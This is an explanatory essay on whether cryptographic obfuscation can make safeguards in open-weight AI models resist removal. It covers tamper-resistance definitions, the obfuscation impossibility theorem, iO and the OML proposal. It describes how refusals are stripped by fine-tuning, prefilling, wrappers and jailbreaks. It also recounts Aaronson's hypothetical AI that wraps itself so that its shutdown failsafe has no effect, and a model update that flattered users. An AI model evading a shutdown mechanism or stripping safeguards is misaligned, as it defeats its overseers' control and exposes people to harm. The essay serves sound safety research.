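# Hiding information and resisting removal as separate goals for safeguards in released AI models

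## What do hiding and resisting removal each ask of a safeguard?

A released model, or open-weight model, is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights and run, inspect or change the model. Amazon (2026) released its model Ergo this way on 1 December, for customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Developers usually build safeguards into such models before release. A model may decline to help with a weapon, leave a faint statistical mark on the text it writes, or shut down when it receives a secret command. After release, these safeguards run on machines the developer does not control, and some of the machines' owners want to remove them.

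A safeguard in a released model may have to keep something secret from whoever holds the weights, or it may have to keep working while that person tries to delete it. Cryptographers have studied this kind of secrecy, which they call program obfuscation, for more than two decades and have proved many results about it. Refusals, probably the most familiar safeguard in released models, have to survive attempts to delete them. It is hard to discuss how far the results about secrecy apply to deletion until both goals have exact definitions.

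### What the holder of the weights can do

A developer trains a language model in stages. The longest is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. An algorithm measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes all those changes at once. Pretraining repeats this step a great many times. Fine-tuning then continues the same procedure on a smaller, selected set of examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost. It can adapt a released model to almost anything, from customer service to automated cyberattacks, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* points out.

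Refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) names two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without this second model. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. Both methods change how the model responds to the request but usually leave what it learned in pretraining intact. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will share it.

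A developer can replace a closed model after release because users reach it only through the developer's own interface. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published the model's weights and nobody can recall the copies.

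The holder of a released model can do what any user of a closed model can do, including hunting for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The holder can also do much more:

- run the model with no filter on its inputs or outputs and nobody keeping logs;
- read every weight, and every intermediate value the network computes on the way to an answer;
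- fine-tune it on any data;
- edit it directly, for instance by cutting out some weights, merging it with another model, or altering the intermediate values while it runs;
- wrap it in other code that changes what goes in or comes out;
- train a second model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, the intermediate values it computes. This includes fine-tuning and direct editing. It excludes wrapping and distillation, which leave the original model unchanged but can still defeat a safeguard. The attacker sees and controls the entire running program, which cryptographers call the white-box setting. A filter that the developer ships alongside the weights offers little protection because the holder can choose not to run it, so the safeguards worth analysing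 are those inside the weights.

### Two ways for an attacker to win

The goal of confidentiality is to prevent someone who holds the program or the weights from learning a given piece of information from them. The attacker has the full code and can run it as often as time allows. The goal must specify which information to protect, and this may be very narrow. For example, white-box cryptography, which is the writing of encryption programs for machines that an attacker controls, aims above all to protect one secret key.

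The virtual black box is at the other extreme. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) uses it as the ideal for an obfuscator, a procedure that rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. Under this ideal, anything that someone can efficiently compute from the rewritten program, they could also efficiently compute by only sending it inputs and reading the outputs. If a password checker met this standard, a person with its code could do no better than a person typing guesses at a login screen.

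Neither version of the goal requires the program to stay intact, so an attacker who removes half the code but learns nothing has failed.

The goal of removal resistance is to prevent someone who holds the weights from deleting a given behaviour within a stated budget while keeping the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues give a now-standard definition. The developer releases weights $\theta_G$ that carry a safeguard $G$. One score measures the model's safety and another its general capabilities. An attacker with unrestricted access to $\theta_G$ but limited computing power modifies the weights into $\theta_G'$ to make the safety score as low as possible. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if the safety score of $\theta_G'$ stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. For refusals, the safety score is the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, and for hazardous knowledge, it is the model's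 error rate on questions about the hazardous subject.

The attacker's budget matters because, as Casper and colleagues accept, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make removal onerous. Tamirisa and colleagues offer 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, because those attackers could train their own model without a safeguard.

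A safeguard and an attack both succeed only if the model stays useful. Overwriting the weights with random noise would make a model highly resistant to misuse, but also useless. Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general capabilities. A model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason may score as harmful while giving little real help to anyone.

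Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, turn the goal into a number. Fix a set of examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, and a measure of error on those examples, the loss $L$. Fix also an attack recipe $A$, which says which weights may change, by what rule and how fast. The resistance of the released weights $\theta$ to that recipe is the first step at which the expected loss falls to a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

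$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, and the value is infinite if the attack never succeeds. For a family of recipes, the fastest one sets the resistance. If one recipe needs 4,000 steps and another needs 60, the resistance is 60. This makes removal resistance hard to establish by experiment, because a test gives an upper limit and the developer wants a lower limit. Researchers also use different units. Rosati and colleagues count training steps and leave out any preparation, while others count tokens, computing power or effort.

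The same paper separates what a released model reveals from how it changes under further training, and the two goals differ in much the same way. Confidentiality concerns the weights as released, while removal resistance concerns every set of weights an attacker can produce from them.

Commercial software protection has long made a similar distinction. *Watermarking, tamper-proofing, and obfuscation* (Collberg and Thomborson, 2002) matches obfuscation to reverse engineering and tamper-proofing to modification, with tamper-proofing meant to ensure that altered code stops working. Some also hoped that hiding would provide resistance to removal. Barak and colleagues describe the intuition that a vendor could mark each copy of a program to identify its buyer, then obfuscate the copy to make the mark difficult to remove.

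### A perfect secret behind a removable check

A small program shows how completely the goals can come apart. Let $M$ be a model that answers any request. Its owner wants it to answer only approved requests and uses digital signatures to enforce this. A signature scheme has a signing key, which the owner keeps, and a verification key, which anyone may see. The owner approves a request $x$ by using the signing key to compute a signature $s$ for it. The program that the owner hands out contains $M$, the verification key and one test:

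$$P(x, s) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature on } x \\ \text{“declined”} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), which proposes models that anyone can download but that work only with the owner's permission, uses this design as an example of what fails. In its framework, an attacker can win in two ways, and the program resists one much better than the other.

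One attack is permission forgery, in which the attacker receives a request that the owner has never approved and must produce a signature that the program accepts. Reading the code doesn't help, because it never contained the signing key. The attacker has the verification key and perhaps many old signatures, but producing a new valid signature from these would require breaking the signature scheme, which is infeasible if the scheme is sound.

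The other is model extraction, in which the attacker must produce a free-standing program that answers as $M$ does. The attacker can do this in a minute by finding the line with the test, deleting it, and keeping the line that calls $M$. This leaves all of $M$, with answers as good as before.

So an attacker cannot feasibly recover the key, but nothing stops them from removing the safeguard. A longer key or a better signature scheme would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to break the cryptography.

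The result depends on which secret the owner named. If the owner had asked for $M$'s answers to be kept confidential, that goal would also have failed, in the same minute and by the same edit, because deleting a safeguard that withholds answers is one way to learn them. A claim that cryptography protects a safeguard is therefore of very little use unless it specifies what the cryptography protects.

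A model with refusal training has no such line to delete. The refusal is spread across the weights, somewhat as Cheng and colleagues want the signature check to be spread through the model's computation. But an attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't need to find the refusal. Given examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, the training algorithm computes which weights to change and in which direction. Researchers would have to measure whether this is harder than deleting a line, and by how much.

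### Behaviours that withhold and behaviours that add

The signature check and a refusal are both withholding behaviours, which keep back something that the program or model could otherwise produce. An added behaviour puts something extra into the output, such as a watermark (a hidden signal that identifies where a text or model came from) or a response to a secret trigger.

An attacker can often block an added behaviour without changing the model's weights. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a model with a failsafe, a command that makes it shut itself off, hidden so that nobody could find it by examining the weights. He then imagines wrapper code that watches for any output resembling an induced shutdown and overwrites it. The failsafe is still hidden in the weights, but it no longer has any effect. In Aaronson's example the attacker is the AI itself,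 but a human with the weights could write the same wrapper.

A wrapper is much less useful against a refusal. If the model declines a dangerous question, the wrapper has only the question and the refusal, and it can't turn those into the answer unless its author already knew it. The wrapper can rephrase the question and try again, but that is an automated search for a jailbreak, and it succeeds only if the model answers some version of the question. Distillation has the same problem, because a second model that sees only refusals learns to refuse. It works better against a secret trigger, since the second model can't learn the trigger from ordinary outputs. Aaronson mentions training a successor without the failsafe as another way to remove it. To get a withheld answer, an attacker generally has to work on the weights directly.

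Secrecy also protects an added behaviour more than it protects refusals. Someone who wants to remove refusals can write a hundred forbidden questions, count how many the model answers, and keep adjusting the weights until the count goes up. Publishing the complete list of refused topics would not make this any easier. If the target is a behaviour with a secret trigger, the attacker may not know what the trigger is, or whether the behaviour exists, and so cannot easily check that an edit has worked. This is a real obstacle, though an attacker who overwrites or replaces enough of the model may remove the behaviour without ever finding it.

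Safeguards that rely on the model's ignorance fit this division less neatly. Unlearning is training meant to erase chosen knowledge from a model, while data filtering keeps the material out of the training data. If unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, the safeguard is still hiding information that the weights hold, and the attacker has to bring it out, which is called elicitation. If the knowledge is absent, the attacker has to put it in, which is called relearning and requires a source for the material. For both safeguards, the model's inability to answer must survive tampering.

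| Safeguard | What the attacker is after | Goal the safeguard needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Answers the model can already give | Removal resistance; the rule itself need not be secret |
| Watermarks | Output that no longer carries the mark | Removal resistance, against wrappers as well as tampering; some designs also need a secret key |
| Secret triggers | A model that ignores the trigger | Confidentiality of the trigger, and removal resistance |
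| Unlearned knowledge | The erased knowledge, by elicitation or relearning | Confidentiality of whatever remains in the weights, and removal resistance against relearning |
| Filtered knowledge | Knowledge the model never received | Removal resistance against relearning |

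## What does the impossibility of obfuscation prove, and what does it leave open?

In 2001 Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box, and they published the full version in a journal in 2012. People often shorten the result to "obfuscation is impossible", which is much broader than the theorem. The proof depends on one small, unusual program, and the easiest way to understand how far the result extends is to look at how that program works.

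### The definition as a formula

The theorem concerns circuits, which are programs that take inputs of a fixed length and are built from AND, OR and NOT gates. An obfuscator $O$ turns a circuit $C$ into an equivalent circuit $O(C)$ that is at most polynomially larger. For example, $O(C)$ may be the square of the original size, but its size may not grow exponentially. Without that limit, a table listing $C$'s output for every possible input would count as an obfuscation, and it would hide everything about how $C$ works.

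The hiding condition is the virtual black box property. For every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that, for every circuit $C$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|}) = 1]\bigr| \le \alpha(|C|)$$

The attacker $A$ holds the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit, which can be read as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the program. The simulator $S$ knows the size of $C$ and, as the superscript indicates, can send inputs to $C$ and read the outputs, but it never sees any code. The bound $\alpha$ is negligible, meaning it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. So for any yes-or-no question the attacker tries to answer from the code, someone with only query access must be able to answer "yes" almost exactly as often.

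If the definition let the attacker output anything, rather than a single bit, it would fail immediately. The attacker could output $O(C)$ itself, a working copy of the program, and for many functions nobody could write such a copy from queries alone. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version they could because ruling it out also rules out the stronger ones.

### A program that betrays its own secret

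Pick two random strings, $a$ and $b$, each $k$ bits long. The first ingredient is a lockbox, which outputs $b$ on the input $a$ and a string of zeros on everything else:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } x = a \\ 0^k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone who can only query the lockbox sees zeros until they happen to try $a$. With $k = 128$, a billion guesses a second for a billion years would give them about a one in ten trillion chance of finding $a$.

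The second ingredient is a tester, $D$. Its input is the code of some other program $P$, and it checks whether $P$ maps $a$ to $b$:

$$D(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(a) = b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof also needs a dummy, $Z$, which outputs zeros on every input. Suppose an attacker receives an obfuscated tester and an obfuscated program that is either the lockbox or the dummy, and has to work out which. The attacker runs the tester on the program's code. If the code came from the lockbox, the tester runs it on $a$, gets $b$ and outputs 1. This works however thoroughly the code is scrambled, because it still computes the same function and the tester uses nothing else. If the code came from the dummy, the tester outputs 0 unless $b$ is all zeros, which has probability $2^{-k}$.

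Someone with query access can't do this. The lockbox and the dummy give the same answer on every input except $a$. The person can write programs and submit them to the tester, but the tester outputs 0 unless a submitted program happens to map $a$ to $b$. Their output is therefore nearly the same whether the mystery program is the lockbox or the dummy, while the attacker's output changes from 1 to 0. No simulator can match the attacker in both cases, so no obfuscator satisfies the definition for this pair of programs.

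The argument works because code, unlike a list of answers to queries, is a short description of a function, and other programs can take that description as input. Vitalik Buterin gives general readers the same explanation in *Obfuscation* (2026), where he notes that someone who has a program's code can at least learn things by running the program on its own code.

So far the attacker has needed two programs, and the definition covers only one. Barak and colleagues join them with a switch, an extra input bit:

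$$F(0, x) = C(x), \qquad F(1, x) = D(x)$$

Anyone who holds an obfuscated $F$ can fix the switch at 0 to get a working copy of the lockbox $C$, fix it at 1 to get a working copy of the tester $D$, and run the tester on the lockbox. Queries to $F$ reveal no more than separate queries to $C$ and $D$. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length.

Circuits need another step, because a circuit's input has a fixed length. The attacker's working lockbox is the whole obfuscated $F$ with one bit fixed, so it's too big to fit into the tester's input. Barak and colleagues get round this with a tester that never has to take in the code. It contains an encryption key and does three things:

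- it gives out the bits of $a$ in encrypted form;
- given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, such as AND, it returns the gate's output, also encrypted;
- given an encryption of $b$, it outputs $a$.

An attacker with the lockbox's code starts from the encrypted bits of $a$ and uses the tester to compute the circuit one gate at a time. This produces an encryption of $C(a)$, which is $b$. The attacker gives it to the tester, which outputs $a$. Someone without the code has no gates to compute and learns nothing from the encrypted bits.

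This version assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, though most of cryptography depends on it. The assumption is unnecessary for efficient obfuscators, because Barak and colleagues show that an efficient obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function, so without one-way functions there are no efficient obfuscators either.

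### Stronger versions of the theorem

One might hope to rescue the virtual black box by asking less of the obfuscator. Barak and colleagues close off several of these retreats.

The most obvious way around the result is to hide less. A developer may not mind if an attacker learns a great deal about a program, as long as one fact stays secret. But adding one more component to the lockbox and tester gives a family of programs for which even this is impossible. An attacker who has any program that computes the same function, however scrambled, can reconstruct the original source code in time roughly quadratic in the scrambled program's running time. With only queries, an attacker can't efficiently distinguish even one particular bit of the secret from a coin flip. The obfuscator fails on this family even if it has unlimited computing time and knows in advance which bit to hide and from which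 attacker.

Another way to weaken the requirement is to let the obfuscated program make mistakes. This matters for AI models because developers routinely compress or round a network's weights and accept small changes in its output. Barak and colleagues allow the obfuscated program to be wrong on any given input with a small probability $\epsilon$ over the obfuscator's random choices. Their first attack no longer works in this setting, because its queries to the tester depend on the lockbox's code, and a malicious obfuscator could predict those queries and put its errors exactly there. They fix this by randomising the queries, and the attack then recovers the source code with probability at least $1 - \epsilon \cdot p(k)$ for some polynomial $p$.

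The impossibility theorem leaves open a looser kind of approximation, in which the obfuscated program only has to be right on most inputs drawn from some fixed distribution. This standard is too weak for some programs. For example, a program that rejects every digital signature is right on almost all random inputs, since almost all random strings are invalid signatures, but it is useless. For a language model, though, being right on nearly all realistic prompts might be acceptable, so this open case is arguably closer to what a developer would want than the one the theorem rules out.

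The extension most relevant to neural networks concerns simple circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much as a basic artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and switches on past a certain level. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of these gates form a class called TC0. Barak and colleagues show that this class contains the counterexample, assuming that certain large numbers are hard to factor. They don't discuss neural networks, but a layered network can imitate threshold gates, so some networks compute functions that no obfuscator can hide, and no method can turn every neural network into a virtual black box. Limiting obfuscation to even simpler programs doesn't help much. The counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, a basic cryptographic tool whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, so a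 class too simple to contain the counterexample will also exclude much of what cryptographers want to hide.

The last extension concerns embedded keys. If secure signature schemes exist, then some are secure in normal use even though anyone can compute the signing key from any program that signs with it. The same holds for private-key encryption. A developer therefore can't rely on the security of an arbitrary scheme to protect a key embedded in an obfuscated program. The counterexample also rules out one strong form of software watermarking.

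### Programs the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem shows that every obfuscator fails to hide some programs, but other programs may still be possible to hide. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It is a lockbox joined to its own tester, a program with no purpose outside the proof.

A program is easy to hide if someone can work out its function exactly by sending queries, because the code then has nothing further to reveal about that function. Password checks are a more useful case, because queries reveal so little about them. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, describe a line of work on programs that accept one secret input $p$ and reject everything else. In an idealised setting where everyone has access to a perfectly random function $R$, the program can store $R(p)$ instead of $p$ and accept an input $x$ when $R(x) = R(p)$. The stored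 value reveals nothing about $p$ beyond a way to check guesses, which the program already allowed. Other researchers have replaced the idealised setting with strong assumptions about particular mathematical problems.

Goldwasser and Rothblum note that the 2001 result allowed that almost every natural circuit could be hidden, but that a later paper by Goldwasser and Yael Kalai narrowed this possibility. That paper showed that a large class of more natural circuits is also impossible to hide if the attacker may have related outside information, as attackers often do.

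The theorem doesn't settle whether a particular language model can be obfuscated. To prove that it can't with the theorem's approach, someone would have to find a fact about the model that is easy to extract from every program computing the same function but infeasible to discover by querying the model. The counterexample has such a fact because its authors put it there. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately put one into a model, but it would be hard to prove that a network with billions of weights contains none.

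### Indistinguishability obfuscation and its guarantee

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker target that their proof doesn't touch. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) has to ensure that, for any two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the same size $k$ that compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell which one an obfuscation came from:

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C_1)) = 1] - \Pr[A(O(C_2)) = 1]\bigr| \le \alpha(k)$$

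The lockbox and the dummy don't conflict with this definition, because they compute different functions (they disagree on $a$) and the definition applies only to pairs that compute the same function. One simple iO, though far too slow to use, lists all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the right function. It turns equivalent circuits of that size into the same circuit, so nobody can tell which one it started from. The survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation* treats practical iO as an approximation to this method and calls the approximation pseudocanonicalization.

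This slow obfuscator also shows why the definition is unsatisfying. Its output is a plain circuit that anyone can read, and Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that for some functions this reveals a great deal. In 2007 they proposed a definition with a clearer meaning. An obfuscator is best-possible if anything an attacker can efficiently learn from the obfuscated program can also be learned efficiently from any other program of similar size that computes the same function.

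The two definitions are equivalent for efficient obfuscators, and one direction of the proof is short. Suppose $O$ is an efficient iO and an attacker learns something from $O(C_1)$. Anyone who holds an equivalent circuit $C_2$ of the same size can run $O$ on it and give the attacker $O(C_2)$. The attacker can't tell $O(C_2)$ from $O(C_1)$, so they learn the same thing, which means it could also be learned from $C_2$. $O$ has to be efficient because the holder of $C_2$ must run it.

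iO doesn't by itself keep an embedded key hidden, because "best possible" is a relative standard. In some signature schemes, anyone can compute the key from any program that signs. Running an iO on the signing program produces another program that signs, so anyone can compute the key from that program too. The obfuscator still fully meets the "best possible" standard, since no equivalent program would have hidden the key any better.

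To protect a key with iO, a designer has to show that some equivalent program doesn't contain the secret. The usual method uses puncturable functions. From the full key of such a function, the designer can make a reduced key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input and reveals nothing useful about its value there. The designer then writes a second program that uses the reduced key but gives the same output as the original on every input. An attacker therefore can't tell the obfuscated versions of the two programs apart, and so can't extract from the original a value that the second program never contained. This method has worked for many cryptographic tools, but each needs its own equivalent program and proof. When Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, describes obfuscation as a way to let someone do certain things with a secret key and nothing else,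 he means programs designed this carefully.

### How practical iO is

For years nobody knew whether an efficient iO could exist. Candidates appeared from 2013 onwards, but many relied on new mathematical objects that other cryptographers then broke. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) gave the first construction whose security follows from the difficulty of problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Their 2022 version needs three assumptions, which concern solving linear equations when some of the answers are wrong, a kind of algebraic group already common in cryptography, and very simple generators of random-looking bits.

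This result settled the question of existence about as well as anything in cryptography does, but it didn't produce usable software. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) welcomed it but warned that simple calculations would take days. That estimate now looks optimistic, since in July 2026 Buterin put the running time of the mainstream constructions at longer than the lifetime of the universe.

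A more recent approach accepts riskier assumptions in return for speed. Many constructions start from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals only one chosen function of an encrypted message. Turning functional encryption into iO used to require running the encryption inside itself, once for every bit of input. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) use matrix multiplication instead. They estimate that this makes the conversion at least $2^{118}$ (more than $10^{35}$) times faster, so that it now takes a vanishingly small share of the total time. The underlying decryption is still extremely slow, and Buterin judges the whole scheme infeasible for now, though perhaps only a few optimisations away from some narrow uses.

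Diamond iO is faster, but its security is less certain. It depends on lattice problems, which are attractive because they may withstand quantum computers, whereas the group assumption behind the 2021 construction would not. But one of its assumptions is entirely new, and other researchers have already attacked variants of another. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), every current lattice-based candidate relies on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

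The prototypes handle only tiny circuits. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter that interviewed the team behind Diamond iO, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table could describe the whole function. The prototype was also incomplete in mid-2025. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, said that it encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, left out the step that turns a more limited form of obfuscation into full iO, and used security settings that might have been too optimistic. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, aims to obfuscate programs with 64 bits of input, enough for eight characters of plain text, and lists the whole plan as 10 per cent complete.

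Outside users have reached similar conclusions. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (June 2026), Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues detailed a signature scheme whose security depends on obfuscating several circuits. They found that even the current obfuscation method with the least overhead added too much, so they built the scheme without obfuscation and left a place to add it later.

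A third approach, local mixing, does not rely on proofs of this kind. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) explains that the obfuscator adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for different groups that do the same thing. Confidence in the method would have to come from years of failed attacks, as it did for the hash functions that protect most internet traffic, though its designers hope AI can shorten that time. Buterin calls it a wild and risky bet because so many attempts at white-box cryptography have failed.

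Practical iO would be a major advance for confidentiality, but it wouldn't stop anyone from editing the obfuscated program. Buterin notes that obfuscation can't even prevent people from copying a program. The virtual black box standard also covers only confidentiality, so the main theorem concerns what someone can learn from a program and leaves open whether they can edit it to remove one of its behaviors.

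## If a model's workings could be hidden, would its refusals be unremovable?

Deleting a refusal is a way to learn the answer behind it, so if a developer could hide a model's workings perfectly, its refusals would be largely unremovable. The derivations below, first for the virtual black box and then for iO, are reasoning from the definitions, not published theorems, and they depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

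### Refusals inside a virtual black box

Let $M$ be a model that answers everything, and let $H$ be the set of prompts that the developer's safeguard catches. The developer wants to release a program that computes

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{“declined”} & \text{if } x \in H \\ M(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer publishes an obfuscated version, $O(f)$, that is a virtual black box. An attacker wants $M$'s answer to some prompt $x^*$ in $H$.

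The attacker can fine-tune the code, cut pieces out of it, or stop it halfway and alter its intermediate values. Each of these is an efficient procedure that takes $O(f)$ as input, and the definition covers all such procedures. The definition applies to one output bit at a time, so suppose some form of tampering finds the $i$-th bit of $M(x^*)$ with 99 per cent probability. A simulator that can only send prompts to $f$ must then find that bit with almost exactly the same probability. Running a simulator for each bit gives an answer with about as many errors as the one from tampering.

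So tampering gives an attacker nothing that prompting wouldn't. An attacker who can only prompt has two ways to get a withheld answer. One is a jailbreak, which here means a prompt outside $H$ whose answer contains the withheld material. The other is to infer the answer from permitted ones, perhaps by combining the answers to a hundred innocent chemistry questions, or by training a second model on permitted answers and hoping that it generalises. If both are infeasible, an attacker who tampers with the model can replace the word "declined", but not with the true answer.

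This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The simulator can send as many prompts as time allows, so $O(f)$ would be about as safe as a closed model whose developer keeps no logs, bans nobody and never fixes a jailbreak. "Efficient" also allows the simulator to be much slower than the attacker, so the argument doesn't give an exact budget. The guarantee covers only elicitation, so it doesn't prevent an attacker who already has the dangerous material from teaching it to another model.

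The choice of $f$ matters too. A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, each based on the text so far. If the developer obfuscates only this step, the attacker can use prefilling, which means writing the first few words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. To prevent this, the developer would have to obfuscate the whole conversation as one function, so that users control only their own messages. Language models also usually pick words partly at random. Barak and colleagues extend their definition to programs that use randomness, and their impossibility result applies to those programs too.

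### What one jailbreak does to the iO argument

No general method can produce virtual black boxes, but cryptographers do know how to build iO in principle, so we can try the same argument with iO. Its guarantee applies only to pairs of programs that compute the same function. The argument therefore requires a second program $g$, the same size as $f$, that gives the same output on every prompt but doesn't contain the harmful knowledge. For example, $g$ could be a model that never saw the dangerous material in training and happens to decline exactly the prompts that $f$ declines.

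Suppose an attacker has a procedure $A$ that extracts $M(x^*)$ from $O(f)$. As in the proof that an efficient iO is best-possible, $A$ must work about as well on $O(g)$, since otherwise it could be used to distinguish the two obfuscations. The answer could then be extracted from $g$ too, so if $g$ really lacks that information, $A$ can't exist. The argument only requires that $g$ exist, so the developer never has to build it.

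Now suppose that $f$ has a jailbreak, a prompt $x'$ that gets it to reveal a withheld answer. The program $g$ can't give that answer, so $f(x') \neq g(x')$. Because the two programs compute different functions, iO no longer guarantees that their obfuscations are indistinguishable. The developer loses this guarantee for every harmful prompt, even if nobody ever finds $x'$. Storing the answer to $x'$ in $g$ as a special case would make the functions equal again, but a jailbreaking technique that works on one harmful question often works on many, and a $g$ that stored all those answers would contain the knowledge it was meant to lack.

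If jailbreaks exist but are hard to find, the argument needs a stronger kind of obfuscator. Barak and colleagues define one, the differing-inputs obfuscator, for which anyone who can tell $O(f)$ from $O(g)$ can also find an input on which $f$ and $g$ disagree, given code for both. If nobody can feasibly find such an input, the two obfuscations look alike and the argument works again. They also show that if any differing-inputs obfuscator exists, every efficient iO is essentially one as well. However, the condition is hard to meet because the searcher has a program for each function, whereas the virtual black box argument required only that nobody could find a jailbreak by sending prompts.

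### Resistance without hiding

Perfect hiding would therefore be sufficient for a safeguard to resist removal, provided that the safeguard has no findable jailbreaks and nobody can infer the refused answers from permitted ones, but it isn't necessary. Suppose the developer could actually build $g$ and published it with ordinary, readable weights. An attacker could quickly remove the refusals, but the model would still lack the knowledge to give harmful answers. The attacker would have to supply that knowledge and train the model on it, and the model's removal resistance would depend on how long that took.

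The impossibility theorem rules out a general method for turning models into virtual black boxes, which is one sufficient condition for making their refusals resist removal. To conclude that no refusal can survive in a released model, someone would also have to show that every model whose refusals resist removal is a virtual black box. A readable $g$ that was slow to retrain would be a counterexample.

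### OML puts a signature in place of the filter

The absence of jailbreaks is probably the hardest of these conditions for a developer to meet, because a refusal depends on what a request means and people can rephrase a request endlessly. In their OML proposal, Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining $H$ as every request that lacks a valid signature from the owner. Rephrasing doesn't help, since the new wording needs a signature too.

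The owner then has to approve every request. In the proposal, the user sends the owner $h(x)$, a value tied to the request $x$. This value may be a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the request without revealing it. An owner who sees only the commitment can charge for the request but can't judge whether it is harmful. To screen for harm, the owner would need to see users' prompts, which would remove much of the privacy of running a model at home.

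The proposal defines model extraction and permission forgery as formal games in which the attacker can get up to $N$ requests approved. In the extraction game, a referee tests the attacker's stripped program on a new request $x^*$, and the attacker wins if the answer is close enough to $M(x^*)$. In the forgery game, the attacker sees $x^*$ first and must produce a permission that unlocks a good answer. A scheme is secure if no attacker within set limits on time and approvals has more than a small stated probability of winning either game. Security in the extraction game is a form of removal resistance, since the game sets a budget for the attacker and requires the stripped model to be useful.

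Cheng and colleagues state three theorems about these games. The first is that no scheme is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approvals, because such an attacker can collect enough answers to rebuild $M$.

The third theorem estimates how many answers that takes. Let $d$ measure the complexity of the class of models that $M$ belongs to. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, an attacker can fit a copy with average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ from

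$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

approved answers to randomly drawn requests, where $C$ is a constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers. The owner has to stop approving requests before $N$ gets that high, although the theorem doesn't show that a smaller number is safe. It also ignores the computing power needed to find the best-fitting copy. Still, it puts a number on the danger that an attacker will infer withheld answers from permitted ones.

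By the second theorem, iO is enough to build a secure OML scheme, provided nobody can forge the signatures. This theorem would turn hiding into removal resistance.

### A gap in the proof that iO is enough

The construction modifies the program with the removable signature check to output useless noise instead of "declined", then runs an indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) on the whole program before release.

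The proof of forgery resistance is sound. Obfuscation doesn't change what the program computes, so any permission that unlocks a good answer must be a valid signature, and producing one for an unapproved request means forging it. But the proof doesn't depend on hiding, so it applies equally to the unobfuscated program, whose signature check anyone can delete.

The proof of extraction resistance has a gap. Cheng and colleagues compare $C_0$, in which the check is easy to see, with $C_1$, which computes the same function but tangles the check into the model's computation. Under iO, their obfuscations are indistinguishable, so a procedure that strips the check from $O(C_0)$ must also strip it from $O(C_1)$. The proof treats this as a contradiction because it assumes the check in $C_1$ is inseparable, which is what the theorem was meant to establish. A procedure that works on both programs doesn't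 help the attacker tell them apart, so it is consistent with iO.

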